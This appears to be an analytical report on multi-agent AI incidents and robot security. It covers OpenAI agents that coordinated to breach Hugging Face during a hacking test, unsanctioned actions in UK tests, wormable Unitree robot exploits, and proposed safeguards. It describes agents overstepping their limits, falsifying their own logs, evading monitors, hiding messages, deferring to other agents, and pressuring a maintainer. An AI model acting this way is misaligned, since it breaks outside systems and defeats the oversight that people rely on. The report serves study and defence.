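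Their best example involves the scoring program. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer marks the answer. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would send a message to the board when the scorer started. One message revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A lone agent could have planted the same program, but it would no longer have been running to read the message.

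The group could also keep working after losing members. Some agents each tried to crash their target program to see whether an easier copy would replace it, even though they would almost certainly fail their own task if this didn't work. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers among agents with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the volunteer apparently went ahead.

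The agents needed none of this to pass the test, since submitting the calculated flag was enough. The board may have made things worse by spreading the belief that there was a second check. Agents that had seen the calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

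### Did the agents want answers or the scoring rules?

The published accounts describe the motive differently. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) gave a similar account based on Hugging Face's own analysis. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

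| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. When the system had to choose a main one, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap, since a record of someone else's successful attempt could provide both a solution and a clue to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of the imagined check. The accounts therefore differ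 mainly in emphasis.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a different agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the other agent complied. But such restraint was rare. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

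### Who established the facts

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, so the evidence that it occurred does not depend on OpenAI. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July.

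What the agents were doing and why is harder to verify independently, because the evidence came from OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI also chose the period to investigate and could remove confidential information from the report. The first transcripts it supplied, about 285, turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered more than 90% and showed tampering the investigators had not known about.

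Agents experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, so that a transcript would show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all of them obvious small tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received.

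The three had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They also could not rule out that the model misled them. The number of agents and the damage are therefore better established than the finer details of how the group was organised.

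### Shared accounts in the UK tests

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted without permission while it was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI, whose models were involved in some of the incidents, says the institute had left internet access on so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The institute had also disabled the filters against dangerous requests.

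The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the best-known case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes this as an attempted attack. According to the Foundation, copies of Mythos 5 also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A ready-made account could save an agent time and let it avoid websites' bot checks, but how much the agents gained from this is unknown.

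Of the three cases, only this one has a known number of runs in which nothing happened. Misconduct occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would probably be between 4% and 15%. But an account created in one run can make misconduct easier in another, so the runs were not fully independent and the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests.

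### An espionage campaign directed by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002, which it described as backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

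The hackers used Claude to divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then had Claude subagents carry them out. A subagent asked to list the machines on a network, for example, could easily mistake this for routine security work. Splitting the campaign helped to speed it up and hide its purpose. Dividing up tasks also helped to hide their purpose in the organisations that Shen and colleagues studied, though by accident.

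Anthropic's monitoring did not stop the attack at first. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent's actions separately fails against this kind of attack. A monitor would have to connect the separate tasks to see what they accomplish together, which is difficult when a customer can spread them across several accounts or across models from different companies.

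Only Anthropic had the full records, so the public account depends mainly on what it reported. The incident is also weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case that agents will form harmful groups, because people set up this group and gave it its goal. A hacker could have given the same tasks to a single agent in separate conversations, though the work would have taken longer.

### Do copies go wrong together?

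William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, published wider lessons from these cases on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI and METR released their reports. He had relied partly on an OpenAI conference talk from earlier that month, so the fuller reports are a partial test of his conclusions.

Anderson argues that copies of a model can turn harmful together even if the model has no lasting hidden goal, because a situation that triggers harmful behavior in one copy also triggers it in others facing the same situation. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the agents are independent, about ten will misbehave each day, which staff can probably handle. If they are perfectly correlated, none will misbehave on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 will on the remaining day. Testing agents one at a time would show a 1% rate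 in both cases.

The Hugging Face case supports the idea that similar agents behave alike. Agents had set up a smaller board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never joined the board. Even if the total was only 20,000, the 1,200 that joined were 6% of them.

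The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board. Sharing a model was therefore not enough by itself to make agents join, which fits Anderson's claim that the danger depends on context.

It is less clear how far the behavior spread from one agent to another, as ideas did in experiments. The agents may have copied each other, or they may have responded separately to the same opportunity. Some justified the attack by noting that their peers were doing it. But participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% after an agent confirmed a working way to read Hugging Face's files, and that news would have attracted agents regardless of what their peers were doing. Anderson himself points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to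 cheat.

He recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family than the models in it. This precaution is sensible but incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol joined an attack led by another OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission in the UK tests.

### Does training for teamwork encourage deference?

OpenAI trains its models to delegate parts of a job to subagents through an official tool. It believes this taught them to look for help from other agents, and the habit carried over to improvised channels. In rare cases, agents earned rewards during training after using such channels, which reinforced the behavior. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

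This helps explain why the agents contacted each other. Anderson expects subagent training to make agents defer to their peers as well. In the records, for example, one agent reasoned that it should "obey collective" before risking its own task, and others waited when a coordinator asked them to hold. Another agent wrote that it should not do real harm to outside infrastructure and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

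But interest in the scorer was a more common reason for joining the attack than deference. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 97 were interested in the scorer, while only 25 included an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons and 21 mentioned helping others. Many agents also ignored requests to pause. When agents did obey, they may have expected to benefit, since they got tools from the board that they could not easily have built themselves.

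To show that the training caused the deference, OpenAI would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the multi-agent tasks. Anthropic's work on the Vending Bench cartels is a precedent for such a comparison. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question because it was outside the agreed scope. Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar subagent training, which could explain the coordination between Mythos 5 agents, but notes that this is unconfirmed.

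### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson also expects rogue groups to pursue more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with a modest goal can often achieve it alone, so the agents that look for partners will tend to have more ambitious goals. Within a group, an agent whose goal requires more influence has more reason to persuade others to adopt that goal. If developers shut down the groups they notice, the groups that survive will tend to be the most persistent and secretive. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face case mixed.

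The agents looked for partners when they got stuck, as his argument predicts. But they got stuck because the test contained impossible tasks, not because they had set themselves ambitious goals. An agent trying only to pass one exam question may need as much help as an agent with ambitious goals if the question has no answer.

Once the group existed, its methods became more ambitious. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might help everyone. In the sample of 100, 66 had an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But the group's goal was still to pass ExploitGym. When its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, the main coordinator seemed to lose interest, although it may also have been running out of budget. An agent seeking power for its own sake would have had good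 reason to stay.

Anderson treats the return of the message board after OpenAI erased it as an example of persistence. The technical report suggests a simpler explanation. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first board, so the model may have learned the trick then. Erasing the messages also did not favour ambitious agents over modest ones, because it removed everyone's messages. The case shows that a banned way of communicating can return quickly, but it provides little support for the idea that the surviving groups will want more.

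### How often, and compared with what?

Anderson chose three prominent cases that involved groups of agents, so the cases cannot show how often agents form harmful groups. Nobody would file an incident report if agents left each other useful notes in thousands of office projects. Even at OpenAI, one team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

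Both the OpenAI and the UK incidents occurred under unusual conditions, in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, which further limits the conclusions. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This is encouraging, but the company tested its own safeguards, and the result may not hold when hundreds of agents are already urging each other on.

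It is also unclear what a single agent would have done. Individual agents sometimes overstepped in the same way with little help. On 13 May, an agent in training used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file it needed for its task. The group may therefore have added mainly scale and persistence to what individual agents were already willing to do.

A direct test would give one set of agents a working message board and keep another set isolated, with the same model, tasks and total computation for both. Some researchers have proposed similar group-level tests. But the original agents would be hard to use again because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove most of the attack, and even OpenAI's own researchers can no longer query it.

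## Security research on networked robots

Suppose that 1,000 delivery robots break down independently, each with a 1% chance in any month. The chance that more than 20 fail in the same month is less than 1 in 500, so an operator with 20 spare robots can nearly always cope. Now suppose instead that all the robots share a security flaw, which somebody has a 1% chance of exploiting each month. The average loss is the same, but as with perfectly correlated agents, the losses come all at once. An attacker can take over all 1,000 robots, along with any spares that run the same software.

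A worn-out motor in one robot doesn't wear out the motors in others, but a published attack can be used against many robots, so the chance of each being compromised may suddenly rise from 1% to near certainty. Security researchers published two attacks on robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, one in September 2025 and one in August 2026. They called both attacks wormable, meaning that one infected robot could infect others without human help. Their reported tests involved at most two robots.

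### What robots from one maker share

Robots with very different bodies can run much of the same software. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, reports that all of Unitree's models share one codebase with two main branches, one for the humanoid G1 and one for the four-legged Go2. A mistake in the common code can therefore affect both a humanoid and a robot dog.

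Robots also depend on the same online services. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud services let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Updates are another shared dependency. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware updates (new versions of a robot's built-in software) and that the robots would still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered in February 2026. This is especially awkward because makers also use updates to repair flaws. Fleet learning could add another shared weakness if an intruder sent false recordings to the maker.

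Most of this research covers Unitree robots, partly because they are affordable and easy to buy, so their prominence does not mean that they are the least secure. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the G1's security architecture the most mature that his team had seen in a commercial robot, even though the robot sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds. According to heise online's *39C3*, Qu and his colleagues were harsher, saying that Unitree protected its own intellectual property better than its users and contrasting it with Boston Dynamics, which had presented detailed security plans. Robots that nobody has examined could be more or less secure than either company's.

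### UniPwn

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an attack they call UniPwn on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it worked on Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access, the highest level of control over a robot's computer. MITRE specifies the affected firmware versions for only two models, up to 1.4.4 on the G1 and up to 1.1.8 on the Go2.

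Makris explained that an intruder could install a hidden program that sends out data and blocks new firmware, so an owner might believe that an update had repaired the robot when it had never been installed. He was also concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. He says he tried to warn them before going public, but they ignored him.

The researchers who found UniPwn wrote that it could create "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's control. However, the proof they published only rebooted a robot. The attack works over Bluetooth, which the robots can use to reach one another, so the researchers inferred that it could spread. The inference is reasonable, but a real worm would also have to work reliably on different models and keep running on each robot long enough to reach the next.

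Official ratings do not settle whether attackers could automate an attack on these robots. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, answered no for the flaw in MITRE's entry but yes for a closely related flaw in the same robots, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025). For both flaws, CISA listed a public proof of concept, which is the category below known use by criminals.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published their findings, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

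### A second robot in Shanghai

Darknavy, the security company where Qu works, went further than UniPwn's published proof at the GEEKCon hacking event in Shanghai in 2025. Its researchers took over a humanoid robot with spoken commands. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that this robot then used short-range wireless signals to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network. The second takeover happened within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

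An attack can therefore spread from one robot to another in practice, and keeping a robot offline does not always prevent it. But the controlled test showed only a single step. Heise online described a botnet of thousands of robots as only a theoretical possibility when it reported on the same team's conference talk.

The team also demonstrated an attack for a journalist. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute and rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist. The researchers said it had taken them an hour to gain control of a four-legged robot made by another company, Deep Robotics.

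### UniBLEed

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1 before publishing UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. He found two ways to gain root access, one over Bluetooth and one over a local network. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes him as saying that an intruder could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, replace its AI models and disable collision detection. A G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so disabling collision detection could lead to injury.

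Laflamme's title refers to "any" G1, but VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2, and rates the Bluetooth attack as highly complex. That version is newer than the last one listed for UniPwn, so an owner who had updated the robot after UniPwn could still be exposed to the later attack.

Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. It worked with Laflamme to confirm the flaws, paid him $5,000 and fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service. One reason may be that the company had only started building a dedicated security team in 2025, according to heise online. The flaws inside the robot take longer to fix. When Laflamme published his findings, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any firmware version that fixed them.

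According to Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), one hijacked G1 could infect the next in range "and so on indefinitely". Laflamme had tested the technique on only two robots in the same room, so he could have shown at most one robot infecting another.

The cloud repair also makes a longer chain harder. The Bluetooth attack needed a digital key for the target robot, which anyone with a free Unitree account could get from the company's cloud. Since the repair, the cloud releases a key only to an account linked to that robot, so an infected G1 should no longer be able to obtain the keys to strangers' robots. But The Hacker News notes that owners could still recover the keys to their own robots, so the repair protects robots with different owners better than robots in a single fleet.

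### Persuading the language model

An attacker who can talk a robot's language model into doing harm may not need a flaw in the robot's ordinary software. Researchers showed this soon after companies began connecting such models to robots. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from the University of Pennsylvania, described the problem in 2024, when Unitree's Go2 and Boston Dynamics' Spot could already be used with ChatGPT. Another early paper, *BadRobot*, used ordinary voice conversations to get robots' language models to break their safety rules.

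By the end of 2025, an attacker could also take control of an entire robot by persuading its AI model. The G1 used a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions, and heise online reports that Qu, Xu and Xiao talked the model into running commands with root access. A better model might have refused, but the robot's designers could also have limited the damage by denying the model root access, which it should not need to answer a spoken request to wave.

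Newer models still often cause harm when they control robots. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on the RoboRisk benchmark. Each model controlled one robot arm, in simulation or in a laboratory.

| Type of task | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | 29 | 3 | A person asks the robot to put a phone in water |
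| Changing an unsafe plan | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies on the path of a cup that the robot has to move |
| Reacting to a sudden hazard | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell |
| Ignoring planted instructions | 12 | 2 | A note tells the robot to put a power bank in water |
| Remembering earlier events | 15 | 2 | A person asks for a pan that was being heated earlier |

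A note with planted instructions is the clearest example of an attack. The attacker needs no radio or access to the robot's software, and one note could mislead many robots that run the same model.

Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, counting dangerous acts that hurt nobody, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand. The two ends of the range probably come from different tests, because 76.92% matches 10 of the 13 physical tasks, while 9.06% matches 25 of 276 simulated runs, at three runs per task. This makes the range a poor guide to how much the models differ. Most of the tasks also involve no attacker, so the rates reflect carelessness as well as susceptibility to manipulation. In RoboHarm, the earlier test with bleach and toasters, models also often carried out harmful requests without being tricked.

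Zhu and colleagues also built a defence in which a separate model checks the robot's camera images before each task, each action and each step that might be irreversible, such as opening the gripper or pouring. The model gives the proposal a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot goes ahead only if the score is above a set threshold. If the model rejects an action, the planner has to suggest another. One task can require ten or more checks, and a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds for each, which would add more than three minutes. The researchers therefore used faster models that only give scores or choose between set answers.

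The defence reduced harm with all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. That is promising, but if each ran the 13 physical tasks only once, a model with a true harm rate of up to about 20% could still plausibly have caused none. Zhu and colleagues also designed both the defence and the benchmark, so an independent test might give less favourable results.

Such a defence might not stop an intruder with root access, who could probably switch it off. It could also become a shared flaw if every robot in a fleet used the same model to check its actions.

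### ASIMOV-Agentic

Developers also test whether a robot's planning model can act as a safeguard. Google DeepMind introduced the benchmark ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026, together with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada writes that the benchmark measures whether an embodied reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. A tool call is a request to use another program, in this case the VLA that moves the robot. For example, a good planner should not call the VLA to lift a pot that is too heavy, and should request human help if it cannot tell whether the pot is too heavy.

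The launch announcements give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, refers readers to a separate safety report for the results. Hansen and Xu present the benchmark as a test of how safely one model directs a VLA. They separately describe the robots' new ability to work together, but mention no safety test involving several robots.

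Results for one robot may not apply to a team. Suppose one robot heats a pan and another hands it to a person. Each robot may classify its own action as safe, but the person still gets burned because the second robot had no warning that the pan was hot. A test for teams could check whether robots pass on such warnings. It could also check whether a robot refuses unsafe requests from other robots as reliably as those from people, since a hijacked robot might send such requests to its teammates.

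Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company also says the feature that stops a robot when people come close is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### What limits an attacker

Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres, so a worm that depends on it needs robots that stand or pass close together. Whether it keeps spreading depends roughly on

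R = m × u × s,

where m is the number of other robots that each infected robot comes near, u is the share of them that still have the flaw, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If R is above 1, the number of infected robots tends to grow. In a warehouse where each robot comes near 12 others, half of them are unrepaired and half of all attempts succeed, R is 3. If the operator repairs 90% of the robots, R falls to 0.6, and an outbreak that starts with one robot ends after reaching 2.5 on average. A lone robot in a house with no others nearby has an R of zero.

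TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* also notes that UniPwn's actual spread depends on how owners set up, update and run their robots. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Laboratories can do this easily, but isolating the robots could disable features that need the internet, possibly including a fleet's central control.

Attacks through the cloud can reach robots at any distance. Qu and his colleagues estimated that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1 robots, and their cloud attack could in principle have reached any that were online. The team also found a way to take over a G1 through the radio link to its remote control. heise online reports that Unitree could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware, not with an update.

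Battery life limits how long a hijacked robot can move, and Unitree advertises about two hours for the G1. But draining the battery does not remove malicious software, which could start running again once the owner recharges the robot.

A physical stop is more dependable if it cuts power to the motors directly, because a button that only sends a command to the robot's computer may be useless once an intruder controls that computer. The humanoid that rushed at the Yicai reporter had already stopped responding to its controller. Even a reliable switch on each robot would be of limited use in a mass hijacking like the one that RAND, a US research organisation, has imagined. If an employee needs 15 seconds to reach and switch off each robot, stopping 40 would take ten minutes, so a large site would need a way to cut power to all its robots at once.

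## Threat scenarios and proposed safeguards

No one is publicly known to have hijacked a large fleet of robots, so analysts have to infer how it might happen and what would prevent it. Several of the premises they rely on look stronger than they did in 2025. But the proposed safeguards have had little testing on large groups, and the laws that take effect by the end of 2027 deal mainly with individual machines and AI systems.

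### RAND's premises

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) argues that a single software update could let an attacker take over millions of robots. The attacker might be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped human control. The paper compares hijacked robots to insiders who turn against their organisation, because the robots would already be in its buildings.

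The paper's worst example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

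The broader argument has four main premises:

- general AI: an AI system can do any intellectual task that a person can, including hacking and directing robots;
- capable bodies: many robots can move around freely and handle objects skilfully;
- onboard computing: the robots carry hardware that can run such an AI system;
- a common vulnerability: one flaw or one update gives an attacker control of many robots.

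The evidence from 2026 most clearly strengthens the last premise. UniBLEed and the flaw in Unitree's updates resemble the route RAND described. A dishonest maker could carry out an attack through an update without needing a flaw, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that dependence on Chinese suppliers could allow espionage and sabotage at scale. But no published attack has spread beyond a second robot, so the evidence for shared flaws is stronger than the evidence for mass hijacking.

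The case for general AI is also stronger, though less complete. In 2026, general language models controlled robots without a specially trained movement model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Similar models might therefore be able to break into robots and operate them, but no published test has shown one model doing both. The models that controlled robots also failed at ordinary jobs such as loading a washing machine.

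Robot bodies have also become more capable, but they are still not reliable. An attacker may need less reliability than a householder does. If each of 1,000 hijacked robots had a 5% chance of completing a harmful act, about 50 would succeed. The attack on the ports would need more reliable robots because its parts have to work together, and blocking the roads would achieve little if no explosives reached the tanks.

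Vermeer and colleagues expect a robot with little computing power to be less useful to an attacker, but the evidence on onboard computing is mixed. Google DeepMind has a small model that runs on the robot itself, while the general model in the HomeBody kitchen ran in the cloud. This suggests that an attacker could also run the AI elsewhere and send commands over a network. Weak hardware is therefore less of a barrier than they assume, though their expectation is still reasonable because remote control is slower and ends when somebody cuts the connection.

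Even if all four premises hold, the attackers would still need explosives, enough machines near the ports, and time to act before anyone noticed. Vermeer and colleagues show how much damage a mass hijacking could do, but they do not estimate how likely one is, and their example is no reason to think one is probable.

### The pyramid and the preference for specialised robots

RAND proposes three layers of protection, which Vermeer and colleagues draw as a pyramid. Safe design forms the base. For instance, a malfunctioning robot should move to a corner or the roadside and wait there. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer consists of legal tools such as liability, mandatory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

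They give examples of possible rules:

- robots receive updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station;
- robots accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers;
- a person can take over through an encrypted link;
- transmitters at places such as refineries tell robots to stay away;
- general AI may not run in the software that controls a mobile robot.

Restricting wireless signals would have made both Bluetooth attacks on Unitree robots harder, but only with stricter authorisation than Unitree used at the time. Sending updates through a charging cable has a similar limit, because a robot that accepts altered updates will also accept them over a cable.

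The ban on general AI would be harder to apply because developers already use general models to plan robots' work, and regulators would have to decide which of these models count as general AI. Vermeer and colleagues themselves warn that a maker could comply with the wording of a ban while evading its purpose.

One proposed safeguard is to favour specialised robots, because a hijacker can misuse every ability a robot has. A hijacked humanoid could stab someone with a knife, for example, but a robot vacuum cleaner could not. Makers would include only the hardware and software that a job needs, and regulators would ask them to justify anything extra. The rules would be stricter in some places than in others, so a robot vacuum cleaner would be acceptable in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre.

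Halving a robot's walking speed removes three quarters of the energy in a collision, but every walk takes twice as long. The robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so a 41 kg humanoid has 82 joules at 2 metres a second and 20.5 joules at 1 metre a second. A speed limit has to be built into the motors or gears, because an intruder could remove one that exists only in software.

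Vermeer and colleagues admit that few, if any, restrictions would be free of economic cost. Their port example weakens the case for specialisation, because it relies heavily on vehicles, drones and locomotives, which are already specialised. Specialisation limits what each robot can do without limiting how many robots an attacker can reach.

### One transaction under four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that software agents trade services with one another in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

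To see how the layers would work together, suppose a bakery's agent hires another company's agent to forecast how much flour the bakery will need. Some requirements apply to the forecasting agent itself. Before it can enter the market, it must pass safety tests, and authorised people must be able to stop it. It must also run in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach.

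Under the market's design, the forecaster has a cryptographic ID traceable to its legal owner. It registers as a data analyst, so it can read the bakery's sales records but cannot order flour. The payment goes into a smart contract, a program that releases money once the work meets agreed conditions. The contract can also block the forecaster from reading customers' names. An AI judge decides whether the forecast meets the conditions. If the forecast doesn't, the contract withholds the payment and alerts an overseer.

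For tasks with serious consequences, the forecaster would also deposit a bond, which it loses if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. If cheating brings a gain G and the overseer detects it with probability q, a bond B makes cheating unprofitable on average when

qB > G.

If cheating is worth $100 and the overseer catches one case in five, the bond has to exceed $500 to deter it. Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. A bond would therefore mainly influence the owner, who can choose a safer agent or test it better.

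Monitoring covers patterns that are not visible in a single contract, such as several forecasters raising their prices together. If activity becomes suspicious, automatic circuit breakers can slow down certain agents or pause the whole market. Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

They also suggest small taxes on interactions between agents. In Anthropic's test with the flooded job queue, a tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have cost the agents $2,400, or about $20.50 for each job the system accepted. That might have discouraged them if they had a budget and a reason to save money.

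Regulation would settle who pays if a bad forecast ruins a bakery. Tomašev and colleagues see company law as a possible model, since a firm can be liable for what its employees do together. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. This could also help careful developers, who may otherwise lose customers because safety checks make their agents slower and more expensive.

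Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust only if they tend not to fail at the same time. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of harmful transactions, only one in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all miss the same 10%, one in ten does. An AI judge and a monitor that share a model with the forecaster could easily miss the same transactions. The market's central systems are another weak point, because anyone who took control of them could switch off the protections or use them against others.

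### Can isolation hold?

The market is supposed to be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. But agents are useful largely because they can affect the outside world, and each channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. As a compromise, they propose a sandbox with a limited number of monitored openings, where people approve actions with real consequences.

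People could not approve every outside request from a large group of agents. If 1,000 agents each made one request a minute and each check took 30 seconds, 500 people would have to be checking at all times. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers.

Agents can misuse even an approved connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, passed messages through folder names in an internal software store. A gate therefore has to control what permitted traffic can carry as well as where it goes. This is feasible for an agent that needs only a weather forecast from one approved source, but much harder for one that has to research unfamiliar suppliers, because nobody knows in advance which websites it will need.

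Robots can receive instructions and coordinate in ways that no network filter covers. A robot's camera can pick up planted instructions from a written note, and the two Figure robots that made a bed coordinated by watching each other, so there were no messages to inspect. Software can check each planned movement, but nobody can undo a burn or a broken vase.

Physical barriers are the older form of isolation. In an Effective Altruism Forum post calling for more work on physical AI safety, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that most robot jobs involving contact currently require a safety fence or something similar. A fence works well around a welding robot, but it would stop a robot from helping a person out of bed. Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework for virtual markets, and their sandbox would probably be much less effective at protecting people from robots.

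### Testing, tracing and stopping a group

Other proposals start from agents or robots already operating in the world. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) compares policies for robots and other physical AI systems in the US, the UK and the EU. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and adds a companion report on managing agents. Reid and colleagues list possible controls for organisations and identify who could apply them, but make no policy recommendations.

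| Source | Testing | Tracing responsibility | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer and colleagues | Evaluate robots for their intended use, especially foreign ones | Liability rules, and beacons that announce a robot's location and status | Remote human control and safe shutdown modes |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Attack groups of agents on purpose to find their weaknesses | IDs that lead to legal owners, and tamper-proof records | Circuit breakers, up to a pause of the whole market |
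| Perlo and colleagues | Certify robots before use, and develop tests for swarms | Recorders like an aircraft's black box, and clearer liability | Clarify who may correct an autonomous robot, and how |
| Casper and colleagues | Test agents together even if each has passed alone | Credentials that show whom an agent acts for, and audit trails | Controls outside the agent that can slow, isolate or end it |
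| Reid and colleagues | Evaluate the system and its agents before and during use | A named party answerable for each agent | Automatic guardrails that act faster than people can |

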